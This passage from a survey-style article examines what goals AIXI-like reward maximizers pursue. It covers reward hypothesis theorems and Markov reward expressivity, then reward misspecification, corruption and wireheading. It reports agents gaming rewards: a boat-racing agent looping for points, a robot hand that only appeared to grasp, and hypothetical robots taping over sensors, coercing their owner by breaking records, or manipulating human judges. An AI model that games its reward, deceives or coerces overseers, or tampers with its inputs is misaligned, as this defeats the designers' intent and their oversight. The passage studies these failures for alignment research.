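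Orseau and colleagues also propose a universal version, which considers all computable reward functions and gives shorter ones more weight. They call this "inverting" AIXI. If the observed system were AIXI, with its rewards visible, this method should favor "reward" even before the reversal, because a function that copies the reward symbol is much shorter than one that recognizes checkmate in camera images, which has to contain the rules of chess.

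The result still depends on how the observer measures simplicity. If only length matters, an observer can turn an agent description into a device description by adding an interpreter, a program that works out the best actions for a given goal. The agent description can therefore be shorter by at most the interpreter's fixed length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well. They worry that this could make everything look like an agent, so they also propose a heavier penalty on long goals. The interpreter argument doesn't apply to AIXI, because no program can compute its actions.

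### Every behavior is optimal for something

Observers need some rule about simplicity because behavior alone never determines a goal. A stone lying in a field perfectly maximizes a reward of 1 for lying still and 0 for anything else. In the same way, any behavior maximizes a reward function that rewards only that behavior.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a precise version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system's supposed beliefs and goal as an environment it takes itself to be in and an event that counts as success. The system is rational under that description if it maximizes the probability of succeeding at least once. They show that every deterministic behavior is the only optimal one under some such description. In one such description, any departure from the behavior makes success permanently impossible.

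Their theorem also covers the reversal. They assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs, including rewards not yet sent. The observer can still say that AIXI wants to win at chess if the observer also attributes to AIXI the belief that, whenever losses bring reward, losing now is the only way to a decisive victory later. This belief is absurd, but combined with the goal of winning, it yields exactly the actions that AIXI takes.

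"Reward" also fits as a description of AIXI's goal if success is defined as an event that occurs after its last cycle, with a probability equal to its total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Maximizing the probability of success is then the same as maximizing expected total reward. McGregor and colleagues have no criterion for preferring this description to the one about a decisive victory, which they count as a limitation of their framework. They suspect that the answer has to do with the limits on what real agents can compute.

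A natural criterion is that ascribing a goal is informative when a short goal and simple beliefs account for behavior that would be much harder to describe or compute directly. The stone's reward function fails this test because it only restates what the stone does. "AIXI wants to win" does very well for the first thousand games, where a page of rules accounts for play that beats grandmasters, but badly after the reversal, where it explains the play only if we add the belief about a decisive victory. "AIXI wants reward" works without that addition, and together with AIXI's beliefs it accounts in one line for behavior that no program can compute.

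This criterion gives the strong claim a more defensible form. If AIXI is nothing more than its behavior, many descriptions fit it, and observers choose "reward" by their own standard of simplicity. But AIXI's mathematical definition specifies how it arrives at its actions, and that formula includes the sum of rewards regardless of who is observing. The strong claim is therefore wrong about AIXI, though it may be right about animals or trained networks, since nobody has written down a comparable formula for what they pursue.

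### How finely to describe a goal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) defend something close to the strong claim for systems in general. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness measures only how well an observer's model fits a system, partly because goals can be specified in more or less detail. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

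The same question arises when AIXI plays chess. It might be aiming to win, to win quickly, to produce a camera image of checkmate, or to do whatever makes the teacher send +1. Someone who watched a thousand ordinary games could not tell which. AIXI's definition does distinguish these aims, because AIXI's preferences depend only on expected reward. If AIXI's lifetime is fixed and a new game starts as soon as the last one ends, AIXI will prefer quick wins because they leave time for more games. The teacher may not have planned this preference, which an observer might describe as impatience.

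Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the agent. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it is only aware of looking for something yellow. This view would support saying that AIXI's goal is chess, since the teacher's rule connects its rewards to chess. But then AIXI's goal would change as soon as the teacher decided to reward losses, before AIXI had received any unusual percept. That makes much more sense as a statement about the task the teacher has set than about what AIXI is trying to do, which has not changed.

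Rajcic and Søgaard's evidence that goals cannot be found inside a system is weak. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. That classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, but they acknowledge that the failure may be due to the classifier. Sorting data points into two groups is also very different from pursuing an outcome over time.

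### Goals that describe reward

Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, ask how a robot that begins with no goals could acquire some. They propose that it forms them from its rewards. On their account, goals are "abstractions that do not themselves determine a desire, but rather describe it". The desire itself comes from a lower-level system, such as reward.

Rolf and Asada would say that AIXI's goal is checkmate, not reward. They define a goal as a set of states that an agent desires to bring about by its own actions, and "more reward" specifies no particular state and is never complete. Their view differs from the weak claim mainly in vocabulary. They use "goal" for the description and "desire" for what underlies it, which in AIXI is the reward sum.

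They also show how to extract such goals. For a single action *a* in a context *c*, they write the reward as

$$r(c,a)=-\lVert h(c)-f(a)\rVert^2+e_c(c)+e_a(a)$$

Here *h*(*c*) is the goal the context sets, and *f*(*a*) is the outcome of the action. The first term is largest when the outcome matches the goal. The other two terms allow for contexts that are better or worse in themselves and for actions that reduce the reward by different amounts. With a heater, for example, *h*(*c*) might be the temperature set on the dial and *f*(*a*) the temperature the heater produces.

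Rolf and Asada prove that every reward function can take this form, so an observer can always find such a goal. Finding one gives information about the rewards, but not about what the agent would do if they changed. In one of their experiments, the reward depended only on how visually striking things were, but the learning system still came to represent objects as goals and reach for them. "It wants to touch the object" would describe this behavior well, although no reward was specifically for touching.

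In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare goals to sentences, which have both a form and a meaning. They argue that in reinforcement learning, the form of a goal is the rewards, and its meaning is the ranking of policies that the rewards produce. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Like two different sentences, two different reward functions can have the same meaning if they rank policies the same way.

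Changing the form of a goal can also change its meaning by accident. In the paper's example, someone who wants to run a fast marathon sets the additional goal of beating the previous day's time. If only improvement counts, the best plan is to keep alternating between getting faster and slowing down. To avoid this, the runner also has to count slowing down as a loss.

By this standard, AIXI's goal is reward even while it is winning every game, because its policy also covers histories in which wins stop bringing reward. Suppose AIXI expects to play 100 more games, with each going as it intends, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the teacher has just reversed the rule. It could follow a policy of winning every game, or one of winning until a win brings −1 and losing from then on.

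| Policy | Expected reward | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always win | 98 | 100 |
| Win until a win brings −1, then lose | 99.98 | 99.01 |

An agent that wanted wins would choose the first policy, and AIXI chooses the second. If the teacher has not reversed the rule, both policies produce the same 100 wins, so an observer who sees only the games cannot tell which one AIXI is following.

Psychologists face the same difficulty with animals. Abel and Ho describe reward devaluation experiments, in which an outcome stops being rewarding. A rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, this is evidence that it was pursuing the water. If it keeps going there, it may just be acting out of habit.

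AIXI would pass this test, because it stops winning when wins stop bringing reward. The agent that values checkmate would fail and appear to be acting from habit, although it pursues its goal just as consistently as AIXI. To distinguish it from an agent that does act from habit, the teacher could change the rules of chess so that the old winning moves no longer lead to checkmate. The agent that values checkmate would look for new moves, while the habitual agent would repeat the old ones.

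## How a stated goal and the reward paid come apart

Designers who want to give AIXI a goal have to get it through four stages. The intended goal is what they want to happen in the world. The stated goal is how they express it, in words or as a specification. The reward rule is the procedure, human or mechanical, that should turn events into reward. The delivered reward is the number that in fact reaches AIXI's input. For a cleaning robot, the stages might look like this:

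| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended goal | The people in an apartment have clean floors, and nothing gets broken |
| Stated goal | "Keep the floors clean" |
| Reward rule | 1 for each minute in which the floor under the robot is free of dust |
| Delivered reward | 1 for each minute in which the robot's dust sensor registers nothing |

AIXI maximizes only the reward it receives. In this example, the stated goal leaves out breakage, the reward rule covers only the floor under the robot, and the sensor can misread even that.

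### Telling AIXI the goal in words

If the designers tell AIXI what they want, it treats the statement only as evidence about later reward, as it does any other observation. AIXI could still come to understand the statement as well as any person does, since its hypotheses include programs that model English speakers and their intentions.

AIXI can still learn most of a task from instructions rather than rewards. Hutter considers a teacher who shows AIXI objects together with their properties, then shows an object alone and rewards the right answer. Without the examples, AIXI would have to learn which objects have which properties from the rewards alone. With them, it learns this without any reward, because programs that encode the pattern predict the examples best. AIXI then only has to learn from the rewards that correct answers are rewarded, which takes a small, fixed amount of information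 however complicated the pattern is.

A designer could give AIXI a thousand-page housekeeping manual and need only a few rewards to get it to follow the manual, but later rewards can teach it to stop.

Suppose that after reading "Keep the floors clean", AIXI assigns a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that reward depends on the floors and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it depends on the sensor. One day the floors are dirty, but AIXI receives full reward. If the first hypothesis gave this outcome a probability of 0.01 and the second gave it a probability of 1, the probability of the second hypothesis rises to about 0.92. AIXI understands the instruction as well as before, but now expects less reward from obeying it.

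### Whether every goal can become a reward

Stating a goal in words cannot change what AIXI maximizes, so its designers have to translate the goal into numerical rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a number the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

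They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. For example, a designer might prefer a history that is certain to happen to a coin toss between two others. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
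- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which of the two is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* whose expected value ranks the distributions in the same order. The designer can then pay the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step changes the utility:

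$$r(t;h)=u(ht)-u(h)$$

Here *h* is the history so far and *t* is the next step. The rewards add up to the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one, so maximizing their expected sum also maximizes expected utility. AIXI's definition allows rewards that depend on the whole history. But Bowling and colleagues warn that calculating them may require a complete memory of the history, which a real designer may not have.

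Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. These require a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that

$$u(tA)-u(tB)=\gamma(t)\,[\,u(A)-u(B)\,]$$

where *tA* is the future A with the step *t* placed in front of it. The step may shrink the difference between two futures by a factor between 0 and 1, but it may not reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

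The theorem applies to two kinds of goals. "Subjective" goals are the agent's own, and the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. "Objective" goals, which include those of AIXI's designers, belong to a designer who sends the reward as a separate signal. The designer of a cleaning robot, for example, may be able to see dust under a bed that the robot cannot, and can make the reward depend on it. But the theorem covers only the designer's preferences about what the designer observes, so if the robot sweeps the dust under a rug and the designer never looks there, the reward will be the same as if the dust were gone.

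### A task that depends on earlier actions

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between choosing a task for a learning agent and expressing that task as a reward function. It proves that no Markov reward function can express certain tasks, such as always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

A smaller case shows why. Bob alternates between two rooms, and in each he presses a left or a right button. Alice accepts left in both rooms or right in both, but not a mixture. Let *V*(*LR*) be the value of pressing left in the first room and right in the second. If the reward depends only on the current room and button, each room contributes to the total separately, so

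$$V(LL)+V(RR)=V(LR)+V(RL)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If each acceptable policy were worth more than each unacceptable one, the left side would have to be larger. No Markov reward can therefore express Alice's task.

A reward that depends on history can express Alice's wish that Bob always press the same button. She gives a reward of 1 whenever Bob repeats his previous action and 0 otherwise. Over ten cycles, always pressing left and always pressing right each earn 9, and any sequence with a switch earns less. AIXI could learn this rule because its hypotheses and policies both depend on the whole history. The button Alice wants Bob to press in the second room depends on which one he pressed in the first. Bowling and colleagues explain that a Markov reward fails because preferences like this violate the fifth axiom.

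Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method that constructs a Markov reward for a task in a known, finite environment, or shows that none exists. However, some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice therefore needs to know which environment Bob will work in, whereas AIXI is meant to work without its designers knowing the environment.

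Even in a known environment, an obvious reward can miss part of the task. Abel and colleagues used a standard grid world in which an agent's moves slip sideways 35 percent of the time. The usual reward is +1 for reaching a flag and −1 for entering a fire. They wanted the agent to move only in safe directions when near the fire and wait for a slip to carry it onward. An agent trained with a reward constructed for this task learned to do so. With the usual reward, the agent behaved slightly differently, even though that reward looks like a faithful translation of "reach the flag and avoid the fire".

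### Goals that no reward expresses

Even a reward that depends on history cannot express some goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the example of an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. A designer might similarly want a robot courier to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the chance of an accident at or below 1 percent.

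| Plan | Expected deliveries | Chance of an accident | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 2% | No |
| Slow | 60 | 1% | Yes |
| Coin toss: fast or stay in the depot | 50 | 1% | Yes |
| Coin toss: slow or stay in the depot | 30 | 0.5% | Yes |

The designer prefers slow to fast, but prefers the coin toss with fast to the coin toss with slow. This violates independence, so no utility function or sum of rewards can represent these preferences. The designer could deduct the equivalent of 5,000 deliveries for each accident. The slow plan would then score 10 and the fast plan 0, as the designer wants, but the coin toss with slow would score 5 and the one with fast 0, which reverses the designer's preference.

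Completeness also rules out goals that treat values such as happiness and justice as incomparable, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). People with such goals can still write a reward function, but they must first decide how much happiness is worth how much justice, a question they think has no answer.

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that scalar Markov rewards cannot express three classes of tasks, including risk-averse tasks and tasks with several objectives. The title is too strong for AIXI, whose rewards need not be Markov. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. A designer who dislikes variance enough will want the agent to choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward produces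 this behavior, but a rule that rewards choosing the opposite does.

None of these exceptions applies to winning at chess or keeping a floor clean, at least as people ordinarily understand those goals, so a suitable reward exists for each. It is harder to write that reward down and make sure it is the one the agent receives.

### When the rule misses the intention

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) gives four reasons why a programmed reward function is unlikely to match what its designers want. The designers don't fully know their own preferences, which already affects the stated goal. Bugs and limited time and computing power prevent them from programming everything they do know. The program has no direct access to the state of the world, only to the agent's actions and observations. The agent's actions may also affect the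 reward in ways the designers did not intend.

Suppose designers want a robot to explore a warehouse, and they reward it for every meter it drives forward. The robot can get more reward by driving in circles on an empty patch of floor, where it never has to slow down for a shelf. The sensor works and the reward is calculated correctly, but it is based on distance traveled instead of new places seen.

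Real agents have done much the same. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. It circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that played Road Runner, a game about escaping a pursuer. It preferred to get killed at the end of the first level rather than play the harder second one.

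A small mistake in the reward rule can produce the worst possible behavior. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) considers an agent that moves between three states. It waits in the first, where the reward is 0, for a chance to move on. It then passes through the second, where the reward is −1, to reach the third, a goal with a large reward, before returning to the first.

Suppose the agent waits 98 steps on average and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and yields a total reward of 99, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the middle state a reward of 5 instead of −1, because it leads to the goal. The full cycle now yields 1.05 per step, but staying in the middle state yields 5. The agent therefore stays there forever. Under the original reward, it would get −1 on every step, the worst possible result in this environment.

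According to Van Roy, the designer has treated a means as an end. This mistake is easy to make because people approve of progress toward a goal as well as the goal itself. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent with a reward function learned from people's choices between short clips of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the agent got stuck at the top of the ladder.

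### When delivery departs from the rule

A good rule can still fail if the agent receives a different number from the one the rule calls for. Everitt and Hutter classify the possible failures in three kinds of systems: those where designers program the reward function in advance, those where a person gives the reward directly, for example with a remote control, and those that learn a reward function from human feedback while they operate. For each part of a system, they ask whether it could be wrong or misleading to begin with, and whether the agent or something else could change it.

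| Part | Wrong or misleading | Changed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | A faulty reward function produces it | A robot bangs its head on a wall to press its reward button |
| Reward function | The boat race pays for hitting targets | An agent installs its own update |
| Agent's observations | A cleaning robot points its camera away from the dirt | A surveillance agent blacks out its cameras so that it sees no crime |
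| Human judge | A person gives in to threats | An agent supplies a drug that makes people approve of anything |
| Judge's observations | A robot hand only appears to hold an object | An agent plants flattering stories in the judge's news feed |
| Feedback data | An agent asks a leading question | A city's AI submits feedback on itself |

Most of these cases are hypothetical, but the boat race and the robot hand are real. The hand learned to place itself so that it seemed to human observers to be holding the object. The observers followed their rule of rewarding successful grasps, but they misjudged when a grasp had succeeded.

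Securing the reward signal does not stop an agent from coercing the person who sends it. In one of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, a household robot's owner rewards it through an encrypted channel, using a remote control that works only with the owner's fingerprint. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. It still receives exactly the rewards the owner sends. Hutter expects that sufficiently intelligent agents may manipulate or threaten their human teachers, but he regards this as a problem with any intelligence superior to ours, not with AIXI in particular.

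Everitt and Hutter also relate misalignment to the agent's ability. They measure misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility and the designers', with both on a common scale, and prove that

$$\text{value to the designers}\;\ge\;\text{value to the agent}-\text{misalignment}$$

This is only a lower limit. An agent with a badly chosen reward can still be useful if it is not good enough at maximizing that reward to find the cases where the reward is wrong. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter thought this was true of most AI systems but unlikely to remain true of much more capable ones. The inequality does not prove their prediction, but AIXI is too good at maximizing reward for its designers to be protected in this way.

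### Three policies for a cleaning robot

The cleaning robot from the start of this section can go wrong in both ways. Suppose its apartment has five rooms. Each takes an hour to clean, and the floor under the robot is dusty for half of that hour. The room then stays clean for four hours. If the robot cleans the rooms in turn, four are clean at any time and the fifth is on average half clean.

The robot could instead stay in one room and remove dust as it falls, so that the floor under it is dusty for only three minutes per hour. Or it could park in a dusty laundry closet, where steam from the dryer stops the sensor from registering anything.

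| Policy | Clean rooms, on average | Reward per hour under the rule | Delivered reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all five rooms in turn | 4.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Stay in one room | About 1 | 57 | 57 |
| Park in the closet | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Ordering the three policies by the reward AIXI receives reverses the designers' ranking, so AIXI parks in the closet once it knows how the apartment works.

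AIXI can discover the closet deliberately. Suppose it has been staying in one room, has 1,000 hours left and suspects that steam might stop the sensor. If the suspicion is wrong, AIXI loses 57 units of reward by trying the closet for an hour. If it is right, the closet yields 3 more units per hour, or 3,000 in total. The trial is worthwhile if AIXI gives its suspicion a probability above about 2 percent.

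Repairing the sensor reduces the closet's reward to 0, so AIXI stays in one room instead. The delivered reward now follows the rule exactly, but the designers still get only one clean room out of five.

They could change the rule to reward each minute in which the robot picks up dust. The three policies would then earn 30, 3 and 0, which is the order the designers want. But AIXI considers every policy, not just these three. It could empty its dust bag onto the floor, vacuum up the dust and start again, which would earn close to 60.

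### Whether an agent could see through the error

Everitt and colleagues study whether a clever enough agent would notice that the reward in the closet is a mistake. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which the agent doesn't know, turns the true reward into the observed one. They measure an agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for its actual environment would.

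"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem: if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a state whose true reward was 0.8 has a true reward of 0.2. The corruption functions also differ, so that the observed rewards are identical in both worlds. The agent therefore acts the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two always add up to 1 per step.

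The cleaning robot's sensor may fail in the closet, or the designers may want the robot in the closet and the sensor may fail everywhere else. The rewards alone are not enough to tell which is correct.

An agent can still lose a lot of reward when the possible errors are limited. Everitt and colleagues also consider environments in which at most two states have a wrong reward, high true rewards are common, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still lose almost all the true reward available, with regret approaching 0.9 per step when ten states might be affected. The same is true of an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward, because it ends up in whichever state looks best, and that state's reward may be wrong.

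The remedy they favor, decoupled feedback, gives the agent information about a state while it is in another one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for being in the closet only when it is in the closet, where the sensor fails. With decoupled feedback, it could go to the kitchen and ask someone there how good it is to park in the closet. If at most *q* states give wrong reports, the robot can learn the closet's true reward by collecting reports from more than 2*q* different states, because most of those reports must be correct. If only one state gives wrong reports, three states are enough. One report is enough if it comes from a state the designers have made safe, such as their laboratory.

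This works when errors depend on where the agent is, as with a sensor that fails in steam. It doesn't help if everyone the robot asks makes the same mistake. If they all judge it by the floor under its wheels, a majority vote will favor staying in one room.

A second remedy, quantilization, has the agent pick a state at random from all those whose observed reward is above a high threshold, rather than go to the state with the highest. If at most 0.1 percent of states have a wrong reward and high true rewards are common, the agent's regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The robot would probably avoid the closet, which is only one of many places with a high observed reward. But it might still choose to sit in a clean room, because the flaw in the rule gives every clean room a high reward.

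Neither remedy works on AIXI as Hutter defined it. AIXI always takes an action with the highest expected reward, so it doesn't pick at random from good actions. If someone in the kitchen told it that parking in the closet was worthless, AIXI could believe them and stay there, because its reward from the sensor would still be 60 an hour.

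## What AIXI does when it can alter its own reward input

The cleaning robot that parks in the laundry closet has found a place where its dust sensor fails. It could get the same reward in any room by taping over the sensor. This would be wireheading, which means increasing the reward received by controlling how that reward is measured or delivered instead of doing the task.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, traces the word "wireheading" to a 1954 neuroscience experiment in which rats neglected to eat so that they could keep activating a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centers. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that rats in later experiments chose the stimulation over food to the point of starvation.

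Definitions of wireheading vary in scope. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the word for an agent's tampering with the program that computes its reward, or with that program's output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement of reward. In ordinary reward hacking, the reward function measures what it was designed to measure, but this is a poor proxy for the intended goal.

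By this standard, the cleaning robot is reward hacking when it stays in one room and wireheading when it tapes over its sensor. Parking in the closet is a borderline case, because the robot doesn't alter the sensor but takes it somewhere it doesn't work. A better reward rule would get the robot to leave the single room but wouldn't stop it from taping over the sensor, because a robot that controls its sensors can satisfy any rule that relies on them.

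### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's input. One part of each action acts on the world as usual, and the other is a program that the box runs on whatever the world sends back. The box starts with a program that changes nothing. The agent isn't told that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box by experience.

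Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A reward maximizer that knows about the box can have it replace every reward with 1 and leave the observations as they are. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward it can get without using it. The values per cycle then have these limits:

$$V_{\text{use}}\ge p\cdot 1,\qquad V_{\text{not}}\le p\cdot r+(1-p)\cdot 1$$

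The first limit assumes the worst for an agent that tries to use the box: if there is no box, it gets nothing. The second assumes the best for an agent that does without: if there is no box, it gets full reward. Using the box is certain to be better once the first limit exceeds the second:

$$p>pr+1-p\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(2-r)>1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The agent therefore starts using the box by the time *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). This comparison leaves out the option of waiting a cycle to learn more, but in the simplest case that doesn't change the threshold. Using the box now instead of one cycle later gains 1 − *r* if the box exists and loses at most 1 if it doesn't, so the expected gain is larger when *p*(1 − *r*) > 1 − *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

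The threshold is often much higher than necessary. Suppose the agent can get *r* without using the box, whether or not the box exists, and that one failed attempt loses the agent one cycle's reward and shows that the box doesn't exist. With *N* cycles left, an attempt is worthwhile if *p* is above *r*/(*r* + *N*(1 − *r*)). The last column of the table uses *N* = 1,000.

| Average reward without the box | Ring and Orseau's threshold | Threshold for a single attempt |
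|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Any probability above 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.009 |

Even an agent that gets 90 percent of the maximum reward for honest work should try the box if it thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the box exists. The agent has nothing to gain only when honest work already gives the maximum.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for *p* to reach the threshold, but their derivation doesn't show that this will ever happen. AIXI might not explore that much. For example, under the dogmatic prior described earlier, it would have little reason to look for a box. The derivation also assumes that the agent can use the box safely and without losing any reward.

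Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they can. Hibbard describes the arguments for the delusion box as incomplete proofs written in a formal style. The arguments apply to any agent that maximizes expected reward and comes to think the box is probable enough, and Hibbard notes that they don't depend on AIXI's particular beliefs.

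### A tile that rewrites the rewards

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a web browser demonstration in which an agent searches a small maze for a tile that dispenses reward. The agent approximates AIXI by considering a limited set of hypotheses and sampling possible futures instead of calculating all of them. In the standard version of the maze, described in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), the agent gets −1 for walking over an empty tile, −10 for bumping into a wall, and 100 whenever the tile dispenses reward.

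For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. After the agent visits it, every percept contains a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. This is about a hundred trillion times the reward from the dispenser.

The agent planned six steps ahead. It explored normally until the tile came within that range, then gave up looking for the dispenser and went straight to the tile. Afterwards it did nothing useful, because every action brought the same enormous reward.

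The agent headed for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have included what the tile did. The demonstration therefore shows what a reward maximizer chooses once it knows about such an opportunity, but not how it would discover one. The size of the reward also makes the choice very easy, since at 10¹⁶ per cycle the tile would be worth visiting even if the agent gave it only a one-in-a-trillion chance of working. A tile that raised every reward to 100 would be closer to the delusion box, because the agent would have to weigh it against a dispenser that often gives the same reward.

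### Four agents with the same box

Ring and Orseau ask whether an agent with a different objective would avoid the delusion box. They compare the reward maximizer with three agents that choose actions the same way but score histories differently.

| Agent | What it tries to maximize | What the box offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rewards received | A reward of 1 in every cycle |
| Goal | The chance of reaching a goal, preferably soon | Observations that count as reaching the goal |
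| Prediction | Correct predictions of its next input | An input it can always predict |
| Knowledge | The weight of the hypotheses it has ruled out | Nothing it can use indefinitely |

The goal agent has no reward signal to tamper with. Its designers built the goal into its utility function, but that function takes only observations as input. If the goal is checkmate, the function tests whether the camera image shows a checkmate, and an image from the box passes as well as a real one.

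The goal agent may use the box sooner than the reward agent. Its score halves with each cycle it takes to reach the goal. Suppose winning a real game takes 12 cycles, but the shortest series of images that counts as a win takes 2. By Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent uses the box once it gives the box a probability above 2^(2 − 12), or about one in a thousand.

This agent differs from the utility agent in Everitt and Hutter's chess example, which scores the actual position on the board instead of the evidence for it. A forged image of the board wouldn't improve the utility agent's score, but its designers would have to specify which states of the world count as winning.

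The prediction agent uses the box because a complicated world is hard to predict. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the total weight of its remaining hypotheses. Suppose the hypotheses that include a box have a combined weight of 1/8, while the true hypothesis has a weight of 2^−100. The agent needs about 3 errors to become confident that a box exists, but about 100 to work out exactly how its world behaves. It can avoid most of those 100 errors by programming the box to send the same symbol forever.

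Altering its input stops the prediction agent from observing the world, and the goal agent also has to replace its real observations with false ones. The reward agent doesn't have to, because it can change the reward and leave the camera image alone, so it keeps learning about the world after it has stopped doing its task.

The knowledge agent scores higher when its percepts rule out more hypotheses. If it programs the box to send a chosen series of images, every hypothesis that includes the box predicts those images, so receiving them rules out none of those hypotheses. To learn more, it has to let real percepts through. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may try the box but won't use it consistently. Their argument covers a version that already knows how its environment works, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

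The argument also assumes that the box's output is predictable. Aslanides and colleagues tested an agent with the same utility function in their maze and found that a tile that produced random percepts could trap it. The agent counted each improbable percept as a gain, even though it learned nothing about the rest of the maze from the noise. A delusion box that could generate random noise might trap the agent in the same way.

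An agent that values only reducing its uncertainty about the environment avoids this problem. In Aslanides's experiments with an unreliable dispenser, such an agent explored about 99 percent of the maze in 200 cycles, compared with 87 percent for the older kind of knowledge seeker.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialized, whereas designers want agents that can do many kinds of tasks without deluding themselves. A knowledge-seeking cleaning robot would have no reason to tape over its sensor permanently, but it would also have no reason to clean the floor unless it expected to learn something.

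### Hutter's comparison with hard drugs

Before the delusion box existed, Hutter had considered that AIXI might hack into its reward input directly if there were no people to manipulate, for example because the reward was tied to the agent's survival. But he thought AIXI would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to improve its long-term survival. He compared this to most people avoiding hard drugs because of the catastrophic long-term consequences.

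Survival matters to AIXI only as a means to more reward, so whether it resists hacking its reward input depends on which plan gives the largest total reward. Suppose a robot has 1,000 cycles left and gets an average reward of 0.6 per cycle for honest work. Hacking its reward input would raise this to 1. In one version, the hack also disables the robot's charging socket, and a full battery lasts 100 cycles. In another, the socket still works.

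| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never hack | 600 |
| Hack at once and lose the socket | 100 |
| Work for 900 cycles, then hack and lose the socket | 640 |
| Hack at once and keep charging | 1,000 |

Hutter's argument holds for the second plan. If hacking is fatal, AIXI has good reason not to do it early in its life. But if it knows when its last cycle is, it will do even better by hacking just before the end. If hacking does no other damage, AIXI has no reason to wait.

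Ring and Orseau point out that the reward agent can still reason and receive information after wireheading, contrary to what the comparison with drugs implies. The hacked robot can still see its battery level, though its reward no longer depends on it. It also has a stronger reason to charge the battery, because each extra cycle of life now brings a reward of 1 instead of 0.6.

Hutter later became less optimistic. In their 2016 paper on wireheading, Everitt and Hutter write that reinforcement learning "is not a good control mechanism for generally intelligent agents". They argue that a moderately intelligent chess agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realize it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward.

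They compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people pleasant delusions but leaves them useless to the real world. They think a reward maximizer would enter the machine, unlike an agent that values states of the world.

### When the agent can lose its code

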